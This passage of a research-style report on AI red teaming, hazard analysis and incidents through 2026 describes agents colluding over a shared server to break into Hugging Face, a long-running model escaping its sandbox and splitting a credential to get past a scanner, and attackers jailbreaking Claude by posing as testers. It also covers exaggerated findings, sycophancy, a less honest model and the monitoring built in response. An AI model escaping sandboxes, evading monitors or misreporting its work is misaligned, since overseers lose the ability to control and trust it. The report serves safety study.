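An analyst working in April 2026 would probably have had hundreds of entries and no way of knowing that these five deserved the most attention. It might have seemed far-fetched that agents with different tasks would divide up the work and attack an unrelated company. By 7 July, an analyst wouldn't have needed much imagination, because most of the warning signs were in the company's own records, but different people knew about different parts of the problem.

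The unsolvable tasks made up only 22 percent of ExploitGym, but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolvable task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solvable one: (93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47. Agents also became more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. OpenAI had let some of them reason for far longer than its customers can, to measure the most that its models could achieve.

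That choice made sense for maximizing the score, but it also gave agents with impossible tasks a lot of time to look for another way to pass. Shostack + Associates' *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident*, a commentary from a threat-modelling consultancy, lists over-reliance on benchmarks among the problems the consultancy regularly sees. It argues that engineers should ask what an improvement is worth instead of concentrating on a single score. A hazard analyst could similarly have asked the test's designers what an agent should do when it can't solve its task.

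### Unnamed, untested and ignored

A developer can fail to prevent a harm because nobody thought of it, somebody thought of it but nobody tested for it, or somebody saw a sign of it but nobody acted.

OpenAI had thought of sycophancy. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Psychological harm in general had been on OpenAI's list of losses since 2022. The failure was mainly in testing until the experts said that the model felt off. After that, OpenAI also failed to act on their warning.

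In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, nothing in OpenAI's published accounts suggests that anyone at the company had expected agents in separate runs to form a group. But the company had warnings after late May. The team that saw the messages and the unauthorised internet access did not get this information to the leaders who later handled the July outage. The on-call staff who investigated the alert on 27 June also recognised that agents were using the server as a message board, but a week later the leaders of the response still didn't know.

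This affected the repair. The responders found that somebody had taken over the server, so they blocked the weakness, removed the shared login and rebuilt the machine. These steps made sense against an intruder and also happened to wipe the message board, but they didn't change the agents' tendency to look for a way out when a task seemed impossible. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents had found another route to the internet by the next day.

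Each kind of failure needs a different response. If nobody thought of a harm, the company may need people with different experience or a more systematic search. If it knew about the harm but had no test, it has to write one and decide what result would stop the release. If staff ignored a warning, the company needs a rule for when to stop and someone with the authority to do it. Hiring more red teamers would not have helped much on 27 June, because the alert had already led the on-call staff to the right evaluation.

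It isn't always clear which kind of failure occurred, because a company can describe a harm so broadly that almost anything fits. The phrase "psychological harm" covers what the updated GPT-4o did, but no engineer in 2022 could have worked out from that phrase that training on users' ratings might make a model encourage people's anger. OpenAI had only partly anticipated the harm, if a warning must be specific enough to act on.

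### Should red teams examine more than the model?

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has become too narrow. In their account, red teaming began as a way to challenge an organisation's assumptions before it committed to a plan, but AI developers have mostly reduced it to a search for flaws in a model that already exists. Developers neglect how the model behaves as part of a larger product, how people come to use it, and the decisions that shaped it. They also rarely consider threats from insiders, and they do most of their testing in English.

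Majumdar and colleagues propose red teaming at two levels. A model-level team would look for weaknesses in the model, much as red teams do now. A system-level team would follow the project through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the design stage, for example, it would ask how the system's parts might interact in unexpected ways, whether users might rely on the system too much, and whether the planned oversight is good enough. Policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the field would take part alongside engineers.

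Both of OpenAI's failures fit this criticism fairly well. A system-level team could have noticed, without sending the model any messages, that the company was using users' approval both to train GPT-4o and to judge it. In the Hugging Face incident, the danger came from the combination of a persistent model, impossible tasks, a shared server and a poor system for passing on warnings. Testers who tried only to provoke bad answers from the model would have learned nothing about the server or the warning system.

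A closer look at the model would also have helped. When OpenAI reviewed the training of the model most responsible for the attack, it found that serious forms of unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had both increased as training went on. In some cases, training had rewarded an agent for getting round its restrictions. Testers examining the model itself could have found these tendencies if they had been told to look for them, so the incident is also evidence that the threat model for model-level testing was too narrow.

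Widening the scope to include the organisation leaves less time for attacking the model. Suppose the health company can afford 80 hours of expert testing. AISI's experts needed more than seven hours to find a universal jailbreak for one recent model. A team that spent all 80 hours on jailbreaks would have a good chance of finding one that hard. If it divided the time equally between 20 subjects, from the training data to the counsellors' night shifts, it would spend four hours on jailbreaks and probably report that it had found none, which might lead managers to trust the safeguards more than they should.

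The testers would also need a wider range of skills. Someone good at getting past a filter may not know whether one counsellor is enough on a Sunday night. A team that has to examine "the whole system" has no obvious stopping point, so it can easily cover everything superficially.

This is a good argument against giving one red team more subjects without more time, but a less convincing reason to ignore the wider system, because some of the most serious problems there take little effort to find. OpenAI recognised the sycophancy within two days of releasing the update to everyone, and its staff noticed the agents' messages without launching any attack themselves. A company can look briefly at many parts of the system and still save most of its testing hours for the few that need depth, which it can identify only after that first look.

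### How organisations limit what testers find

Even a red team with a broad brief depends on managers who want to hear the results. For *Organization Matters*, researchers interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming of generative AI or worked closely with it. They found three recurring obstacles, which they call resistance, mediocrity and inertia.

Resistance was strongest when testing came late. Eleven interviewees described red teaming that began after the software was built, and four described testing just before release. By then, a serious finding could mean expensive changes and a delay. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team broke into an AI weather-forecasting system and paused its sensors. The defenders could not fix the flaw, and the managers angrily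 ordered the testers to stop attacking.

The researchers use "mediocrity" to mean doing only what regulators require. In a government project, an outside expert received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, the team discussed only the keywords managers had assigned. An engineer at an online shop said her company was content to be second-worst in the industry at complying with safety rules, since regulators would probably go after the worst. A list of forbidden words is easy to check, but testers who follow it closely would miss a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in polite language.

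Some testers fell into habits because they knew the system too well. Those who worked closely with the developers knew how they had trained the model, and tended to look for faults where this suggested they would be. One manager told a tester not to bother with attacks that were already on the internet because the engineers would have fixed them, but that assumption was worth testing too.

Few of the testers used research on the people they were supposed to protect. When interviewers asked who those people were, the answers included teenagers, an online shop's customers, and people who are easily deceived. Specialists couldn't always supply the missing knowledge. A company developing an AI therapist consulted psychologists, but users were often confused or annoyed when the AI gave them standard psychological questionnaires, and many were too impatient to finish, so the company shortened them.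 The psychologists knew how patients respond to a therapist, but patients might not respond to a chatbot in the same way.

Red teamers often had little power to make others act on their findings. In one project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Such teams may find a serious flaw but be unable to get a release delayed.

The study can't show how common these problems are. The researchers recruited people through social networks and personal referrals. The interviewees were 26 years old on average, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. They gave their side of disputes with managers. Chinese rules on online content may explain some of the reliance on keyword lists, but the pressure to release on time is unlikely to be unique to China.

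OpenAI describes a different problem. With GPT-4o, managers listened to the experts but gave more weight to the numbers. With the agents' messages, the people who had seen the warning signs were not the ones leading the response. Nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that managers told testers to keep quiet in either case. These explanations come mostly from OpenAI. METR investigated how the agents behaved, but not why the company's staff let the evaluation continue.

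## What happens when threats change faster than the tests?

Suppose the health company fixes everything its red team finds and releases the chatbot in March. By September, the chatbot runs on a newer language model and can read photographs of prescriptions, and thieves have learned tricks that nobody knew in March. The red team's results are now out of date, even if the testers made no mistakes.

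### Four kinds of change

The developer may update the model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, about eleven weeks after Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), the company's policy at the time required a full set of safety evaluations only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through them, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so Anthropic ran a shorter set of tests, some only in English.

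The results were mostly similar to those for Opus 4 or slightly better. For example, the share of harmless replies to forbidden requests rose from 97.3 to 98.8 percent. The model did slightly worse on some tests for cheating on coding tasks. A shorter check seems reasonable for a small update, but OpenAI also expected the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic to be fairly subtle.

A model can also gain tools or new kinds of input. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group of attackers had connected its coding agent, Claude Code, to ordinary hacking software. The model could then carry out attacks as well as describe them. The health chatbot can now read photographs, which is a smaller change, but it lets an attacker put instructions in a picture.

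Attackers also invent new techniques. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes one called Crescendo, which researchers published in 2024. The attacker starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards a forbidden one, relying on the model's tendency to stay consistent with the conversation so far. A company that tested its chatbot only with single messages in 2023 would not have learned whether this attack worked, so a clean result would have become less reassuring in 2024 even if the chatbot had not changed.

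Finally, attackers get better AI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026. That was more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find such flaws by itself. Defenders probably found many of these flaws, since Anthropic had given some organisations early access to fix their software. But an attacker with a similar model could find flaws just as quickly, including in programs that passed a security test the year before.

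The best available model changes often. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of capability. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and each held it for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, including some within the margin of error, so the number of clear improvements is smaller. Even so, a company that tests every three months can expect the lead to change about twice between rounds. The company's chatbot may still run on the same model, but an attacker may have a better one.

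### How many weaknesses are open at once?

A simple model, with figures chosen only for illustration, shows how well testing and repair keep pace with new attacks. Suppose new working attacks on the health chatbot appear at a rate of r per month. The company tests every T months, finds every working attack, and takes d months to repair each weakness.

On average, a technique appears halfway between two rounds of testing. It therefore works for T/2 months before the testers find it and for another d months until the engineers fix it. Multiplying this time by the rate gives the average number of open weaknesses, just as a hospital can multiply daily admissions by the average length of stay to get the number of patients:

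average number open = r × (T/2 + d)

With two new techniques a month, tests every three months and two weeks for repairs, the average number of techniques that still work is 2 × (1.5 + 0.5) = 4. The number rises from one just after a round of repairs to seven just before the next. Testing twice as often reduces the average to 2 × (0.75 + 0.5) = 2.5 rather than 2, because repairs still take two weeks. Even continuous testing would not reduce the average below r × d = 1.

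Real testers don't find everything. Suppose each round finds only half of the open weaknesses. A technique then waits 1.5 months for the first round and, on average, another three months because testers miss it. With two weeks for the repair, it works for five months in total, and the average number open rises to 10. If q is the share that each round finds, the general formula is:

average number open = r × [T × (1/q − 1/2) + d]

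| Testing schedule | Share found each round | Average number open |
|---|---|---|
| Every three months | All | 4 |
| Every six weeks | All | 2.5 |
| Continuous | All | 1 |
| Every three months | Half | 10 |
| Every six weeks | Half | 5.5 |

In this example, the company gains more from testers who find everything (10 down to 4) than from running the weaker test twice as often (10 down to 5.5). The comparison also makes the weaker test look better than it is, because it assumes that each round has a fresh chance of finding what the last one missed. If the same people try the same prompts every time, they will keep missing the same techniques, and the number of missed techniques will grow without limit.

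The model leaves out a lot. It counts a trick that produces a rude answer the same as one that exposes every patient's record, and it omits updates that open or close many weaknesses at once. The company also doesn't know r. It could roughly estimate r by keeping one version of the chatbot unchanged, trying each month's newly published attacks on it and counting how many work, but that would miss techniques that attackers keep to themselves.

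### Why last year's attacks overstate safety

An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to beat a particular defence. In 2025, researchers tried adaptive attacks on published defences and found that most failed, although they had done well against fixed sets of attacks.

A fixed set of tests becomes easier to pass as it gets older, because developers can train a model on it or block the attacks it contains one by one. Meanwhile, attackers give up methods that stop working, so their attempts look less and less like those in the tests.

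Suppose the health chatbot blocks 98 percent of attempts that use last year's tricks but only 40 percent of attempts that use newer ones. If nine in ten attempts by real thieves use the newer tricks, the chatbot blocks about 46 percent of their attempts (0.1 × 98 + 0.9 × 40). A company that tested only with last year's list would report 98 percent.

Repeated rounds of attack and repair help but don't remove the problem. Dheekonda and colleagues cite Microsoft's Phi-3 models, which remained vulnerable to new techniques after several rounds.

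Old attacks, like the 500 questions about pounds and kilograms, are still worth running because an update can bring back a weakness that engineers had fixed.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude Code to try to break into the computers of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of these attempts succeeded. It calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it.

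People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Copies of Claude mapped the networks, searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to intelligence officers. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

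Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work. The attackers got round this by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Their software also split the attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, such as checking whether a password worked. Most of the hacking tools were free and widely available, so the group's main contribution was the software that connected these tools to Claude and tracked progress.

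The deception worked long enough to start the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection. At the campaign's peak, the group made several requests per second, far faster than a person could type. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning affected organisations.

Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic regards this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

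### What Anthropic had tested before release

Anthropic doesn't say which version of Claude the group used. Its newest Opus model in mid-September was Opus 4.1, an update of Opus 4. The company had tested Opus 4's hacking skills in some depth before releasing it in May.

Pattern Labs, an outside company now called Irregular, carried out part of this work. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* reports that Opus 4 solved 31 of 48 challenges and the smaller Sonnet 4 solved 25. The challenges covered attacks on websites and networks, code-breaking, and finding and exploiting flaws in programs. Anthropic's system card for the two models also lists network challenges with a "cyber harness", which suggests that its testers had considered what the models could do with additional software.

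According to Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), Opus 4 was much better than earlier models at multi-step attacks, but it still had trouble sticking to a long plan when something unexpected happened. Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4 would comply with malicious coding requests, and got similar results when it repeated three of these tests on Opus 4.1.

Anthropic's threat model therefore clearly covered the general danger, but the tests may have underestimated how much attackers could add to the model's abilities with their own software. GTG-1002's software stored the state of each attack, decided when to move to the next stage and combined the results of many sessions, which would have made up for much of the weakness in long-term planning that the testers had found. If the group used one of these models, an accurate finding about the model in July would have been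 a poor guide to what a skilled group could do with it in September.

Dividing the attack into small tasks also defeats a common type of test. In the shorter evaluation of Opus 4.1, graders checked single replies to requests that were either clearly forbidden or acceptable. A request to check a password could reasonably pass such a test, because legitimate security work includes the same task. Somebody has to look at hundreds of tasks together to recognise the attack. Anthropic did this by monitoring real use, but the group had already broken into some of its targets.

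### The doubts about Anthropic's account

Several security experts didn't believe Anthropic's version of the story. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that Daniel Card, a security researcher, called it a "marketing stunt". Kevin Beaumont, another security expert, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same attackers. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, who refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could.

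Beaumont's complaint is the most serious, because without such traces outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's account. The figure of 80 to 90 percent is especially hard to judge. It comes from Anthropic's analysis of its own records and depends on how much weight the analysts gave to choosing a target compared with the thousands of routine requests that followed.

Anthropic offers a partial answer to Tentler. The attackers lied about who they were and hid the purpose of each task, which honest researchers may be less willing to do. But this doesn't fully explain why the deception worked on Claude so consistently.

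In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with nobody directing them. This doesn't confirm the account of September 2025, which involves an older model and a different company's records, but it does make that account more plausible. It is no longer reasonable to doubt it just because an AI agent supposedly did most of the work.

### How attackers have adapted since

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second.

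The researchers acknowledge that some of that rise may reflect better detection. They also left out accounts whose activity they couldn't describe in enough detail, and they designed the risk score themselves. However, they noticed that requests for help building malicious programs became less common, while requests for help inside a network the attacker had already entered became more common.

The study also casts doubt on planning a red-teaming campaign by working through a catalogue of techniques. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, but it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts with medium scores. Guru and colleagues conclude that it stood out because its software let Claude connect those techniques into a whole attack. MITRE's catalogue has no entry for combining techniques in this way. A red team could test all 30 separately and still not learn what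 happens when an agent combines them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by August 2026, the methods Anthropic first described in GTG-1002's state-sponsored campaign had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including criminals and lone activists. Anyone can now download software that does much of what GTG-1002 had to build tools for. A threat model from early 2025 that assumed only well-funded governments could carry out such attacks would be badly out of date.

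Some attackers no longer needed their own accounts. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole AI access keys from companies they had hacked, and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The health company had limited its imaginary thief to five ordinary accounts. After this report, it would have to consider a thief who uses a clinic's account, with the clinic's higher limits and good reputation.

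The clearest example of adaptation comes from a group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and links to Russian espionage. Its AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. Anthropic warns that attackers could now, at least in theory, get past new defences faster than defenders can produce them.

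Those defences were security products, not the safeguards of an AI model. The simple model of open weaknesses treats r as fixed, but r would rise if attackers responded to AI safeguards in the same way, because each repair would prompt them to look for a replacement. If half of all repairs led to a new technique that works, the rate would rise from two techniques a month to 2 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 4, and the average number of open weaknesses would double from 4 to 8.

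These reports describe the cases that Anthropic considered most notable, and Anthropic sees only how people use Claude. It found no misuse of its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Anthropic partly credits the models' safeguards. That may be right, but Claude Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three months when the reporting period ended, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

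### Red teaming in hours

AI could speed up the testers as well. Dheekonda and colleagues, who work for Dreadnode, claim that the company's agent can reduce red teaming from weeks to hours.

A tester tells the agent in plain English what to look for. The agent chooses from more than 45 kinds of attack, 450 ways of disguising or rewording a prompt, and 130 ways of scoring the answer. It runs the attacks, sorts the results by severity and writes the report. Without the agent, testers would have to write code to connect these pieces and rewrite it whenever an approach failed.

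In their trial, the agent attacked Llama Scout, a Meta model from 2025, with 68 harmful goals, three kinds of attack and five kinds of disguise. Without anyone writing code by hand, it made 7,727 attempts in about three hours, and about 85 percent of its attacks succeeded.

The trial supports the claim that an agent can remove much of the routine work. It is weaker evidence that the agent does the work well, because Dheekonda and colleagues didn't compare its choices with those of experts. They explain that the trial was short because it used few kinds of attack, and that a full assessment takes days. Most importantly, they caution that no fixed catalogue can be complete because people keep inventing new attacks.

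In the model, the agent mainly reduces T, the time between tests. It can also raise q for techniques in its catalogue, because it doesn't get tired or forget one. But q is zero for any technique that isn't in the catalogue and that the agent can't build by combining others.

Suppose the catalogue covers one of the two new techniques that appear each month. The company runs the agent every week, or every 0.25 months, and still brings in its human red team every three months. If each finds everything it can, an average of 1 × (0.125 + 0.5), or about 0.6, covered techniques remain open. For the other techniques, the average is 1 × (1.5 + 0.5) = 2. The total is about 2.6, down from 4, although the company now tests twelve times as often.

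If good weekly reports led managers to cancel the human red team, techniques missing from the catalogue would accumulate at one a month. After a year there would be 12, and every weekly report might still be clean. To avoid this, somebody has to keep adding techniques to the catalogue, and the time this takes becomes part of the delay.

Attackers can also use this kind of tool to try hundreds of disguises, because Dreadnode built its agent on software that anyone can download. Automation may therefore raise r while it reduces T.

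### Language models as hazard analysts

A hazard analysis also goes out of date, as OpenAI's rating of Codex for safety-critical systems did. Repeating the analysis takes skilled people weeks, so a company may be tempted to keep the old one when it adds a feature. If a language model could do some of the work, it would be easier to repeat the analysis after every change.

In an early test of this idea, Qi, Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT carry out parts of an STPA (*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, 2023). They used two systems for which human experts had already published an analysis: a car's automatic emergency brake and a system that adjusts households' demand for electricity. In the simplest arrangement, they gave ChatGPT brief instructions once and took what it produced. In others, people and ChatGPT exchanged information repeatedly.

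ChatGPT was too unreliable to use alone, but with more exchanges between it and the experts, the two together could do better than the experts had done alone. Instructions written for STPA made the results more relevant, but also more cautious and less complete. That trade-off matters because a short list of sensible hazards looks more convincing than a long, untidy one that includes the hazard everyone else forgot.

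The study covered the unsafe control actions but not the explanations of how each could happen. A language model could easily write "the chatbot stays silent when no counsellor has joined" from a general description of the system. To find the cause, it would need information about how two groups of programmers had understood "transfer accepted".

Qi and colleagues expected language models to be most useful for risks that are well known in general but that a particular team has overlooked. They thought human specialists would still have to find risks too new or too specific to appear in the model's training data. A technique that an attacker invented last week is one of those risks, unless someone describes it to the model.

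Language models have improved greatly since 2023, so the finding that they are inadequate on their own may no longer hold. By 2026, research had turned to the safety of the tools themselves, as in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* An outdated description of the system would mislead such a tool as easily as a doctored one, and even a better model can't add a missing server to a diagram if it has no other information about that server.

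A language model shortens T for hazard analysis because the company can repeat the analysis in days when it adds photographs. It may also raise q if human analysts work with it rather than simply accept its list. It doesn't affect d, because engineers still have to make the changes.

### Rapid repair

Developers can also try to reduce d. They can take a few examples of a new attack, have a language model write many variations, and train a filter to recognise them, without waiting for engineers to understand the attack fully. The filter should then block similar attacks that nobody has tried yet.

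If this cut repairs from two weeks to about three days, or 0.1 months, the average in the original example would fall from 4 to 2 × (1.5 + 0.1) = 3.2. The gain is small because most of the delay comes before anyone finds the weakness. Faster repair would help proportionally much more at a company that already tests every week. If those tests found everything, the average would fall from 2 × (0.125 + 0.5) = 1.25 to 2 × (0.125 + 0.1) = 0.45. The minimum, r × d, would fall from 1 to 0.2.

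The examples can come from real attacks as well as from tests. After the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic improved the classifiers that look for malicious cyber activity and began work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier. Anthropic doesn't report how long the improvements took. Developers who learn from real attacks can respond before the next round of tests, but only after somebody has tried the technique on a real target.

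A hurried filter can block legitimate questions. If the health company trained one on three attempts to obtain an overdose, it might also block parents asking about the safe limit for a child. Engineers would need to test the filter on ordinary questions before switching it on, which adds to d again.

Rapid repair also depends on somebody noticing the attack. A campaign that sends several requests a second gives the developer plenty of examples. But if a thief finds one new phrasing and uses it to copy 200 health records in an evening, sending requests no faster than an ordinary customer, the developer may notice nothing unusual until a patient complains.

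## What can make up for the limits, and what do the rules require?

Most remedies for the limits of hazard analysis and red teaming bring in evidence from real use or from outsiders, or make someone act on that evidence sooner. For example, a patient who complains that a stranger has seen her health records gives the company information that its analysts and testers didn't have. The right remedy depends on whether the company ran too few trials, drew its threat model too narrowly or reacted too slowly.

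### When to reopen the hazard list

The cheapest remedy is to connect the two methods. Every hazard on the list gets a test, and every surprising test result gets an entry on the list. Next to each rating, the analysts also write what the rating depends on and what event should make them look at it again. For the health chatbot, some of these notes might be:

| The rating assumes that | Reopen it when |
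|---|---|
| The chatbot can't read photographs | It accepts any new kind of input |
| A thief has at most five ordinary accounts | Anyone reports attackers using stolen business accounts |
| Testers got no excessive dose in 10,000 attempts | The supplier changes the language model |
| A counsellor joins within two minutes | The weekly report shows longer waits |

These notes help with a narrow threat model and a slow cycle. They might have caught the expired Codex rating, because somebody would have had to write down that the rating depended on Codex failing at large programs. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has similar triggers for its safety reports under EU rules. OpenAI reconsiders the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and must revise one if further training changes what the model can do or a new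 integration raises the risk. The event-based triggers are probably more useful than the six-month limit, since the best available model changes about every seven weeks.

Reopening the list takes time. If each of the four events above happened three times a year and took an analyst a week to handle, the analyst would spend 12 weeks a year on them. Managers could avoid much of this work by wording the triggers so narrowly that they never apply.

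### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives the system to a small group and lets more people in only if nothing serious goes wrong. Suppose the health company opens its chatbot to 1 percent of its users, who have 100,000 conversations a day. A dangerous answer that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would then appear about ten times a day, compared with 1,000 times if everybody had access. A red team that ran 10,000 tests would have a 37 percent chance of missing that answer. But the people who receive it in a staged release are real users, and the company learns from these cases only if somebody recognises the answers as dangerous.

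OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a staged release inside the company. Staff had limited access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had earlier disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. In one task, they told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the public benchmark it was working on had instructions to post results on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub.

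In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. Its output included an open explanation that this was to get past the scanner.

OpenAI's tests had caught neither kind of behaviour, so the company paused access. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until the user has checked it. When OpenAI replayed a few of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and, some weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

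This is good evidence that limited use reveals failures that tests miss. It is weaker evidence that the repairs worked, because OpenAI chose the situations, graded the results and published no counts, and because the model doesn't always do the same thing when a situation is replayed. A pause also can't take back information that has already got out. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other people had seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. That did no harm, but OpenAI couldn't have taken back stolen health records either.

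On the day OpenAI published this account, it was working out that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They had done so during an evaluation, which didn't count as a release. OpenAI has since extended the idea in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, which divides a model's life into research, internal use and public use, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage.

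### Monitoring and incident reports

Monitoring helps developers discover failures sooner. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring system OpenAI expanded after the Hugging Face attack. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a likely serious violation is a false alarm.

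Those two limits add up to an hour, the same time the long-running model took to find a way out of its sandbox. This kind of monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

A monitor doesn't widen the threat model, because somebody has to decide what it detects. One designed to detect data theft would not flag a widower who talks to the health chatbot every evening and has stopped visiting his daughter. Complaints and interviews with a sample of users might reveal this.

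Incident reports let companies learn from each other's failures, but their usefulness depends heavily on what counts as an incident. The blogger thezvi argues in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that a model's attempt to do something forbidden should count even if a safeguard stops it. That seems right, because a blocked attempt reveals the same tendency as a successful one without anyone being hurt. It would also mean many more reports to read.

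### Outsiders and employees with bad news

A bounty programme that never closes adds trials and keeps up with new techniques. The best evidence for leaving one open is Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025, which would have ended with a clean result if it had lasted five days instead of seven. An open programme needs prize money and people to read every report, including the bad ones.

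Outsiders who find flaws uninvited need legal protection, such as the safe-harbour terms, and somebody to take their reports seriously. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story, reports that independent researchers found flaws that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications, and others that would have exposed users' chats. The researchers said the company initially disregarded them, while OpenAI's spokesman said it had acted immediately.

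The same story reports that two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before the Hugging Face attack because they worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees had identified an important weakness, since OpenAI's monitoring did not cover the evaluation that went wrong.

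More red teamers would not have improved on that warning. It might have helped to require an executive to answer every safety warning in writing within a week, with unanswered warnings going to the board. Such a rule would take little time or money. But executives could still have given the same answer in writing, so somebody outside the project also needs the power to overrule them.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

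Independent evaluators with access to a developer's internal records can look for problems that nobody would see by sending messages to the finished model. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

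The terms are in thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes both sides. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions
- strong tests and red teaming do not provoke such behaviour
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

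Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise, because the evaluators get access according to what each assessment needs, not the access an employee has. The restriction on conversations may matter more than it first appears. The failures before the Hugging Face attack were partly about who knew what and whom they told, which an evaluator would learn mainly by talking to people. Apollo's four claims also concern models and safeguards, not managers. Embedded evaluators can therefore correct a narrow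 threat model only if their own brief is broader than the company's.

### Rules for stopping

After an agent in training got around a network restriction on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since described a control that can stop a research workload from producing more output within 35 seconds of a stop command. The control is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research team doesn't have to build its own.

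Somebody still has to give the command, and on 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue. A stop rule leaves less to their judgment by setting in advance which result or warning will halt the work. Under guidelines OpenAI published in September, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. Staff then have to justify continuing the run, instead of having to justify a stop as they would have in June.

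Safety requirements cause delays. In August, OpenAI still had a significant number of projects on hold until it could move them to more secure systems, and in November it acknowledged that its new requirements slow down releases. Stopping can also hurt users. If the health company shut down its chatbot for an hour, it would prevent more than 400,000 conversations, some with people in danger. Its rule could instead require switching off only the answers about doses and keeping the link to the counsellors working.

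OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to thezvi, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to act without the user's permission. The cancellation is a clear improvement on April 2025, when OpenAI released the sycophantic update despite its experts' doubts. But Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Holding back a model that users liked would be stronger evidence.

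### What a safety case contains

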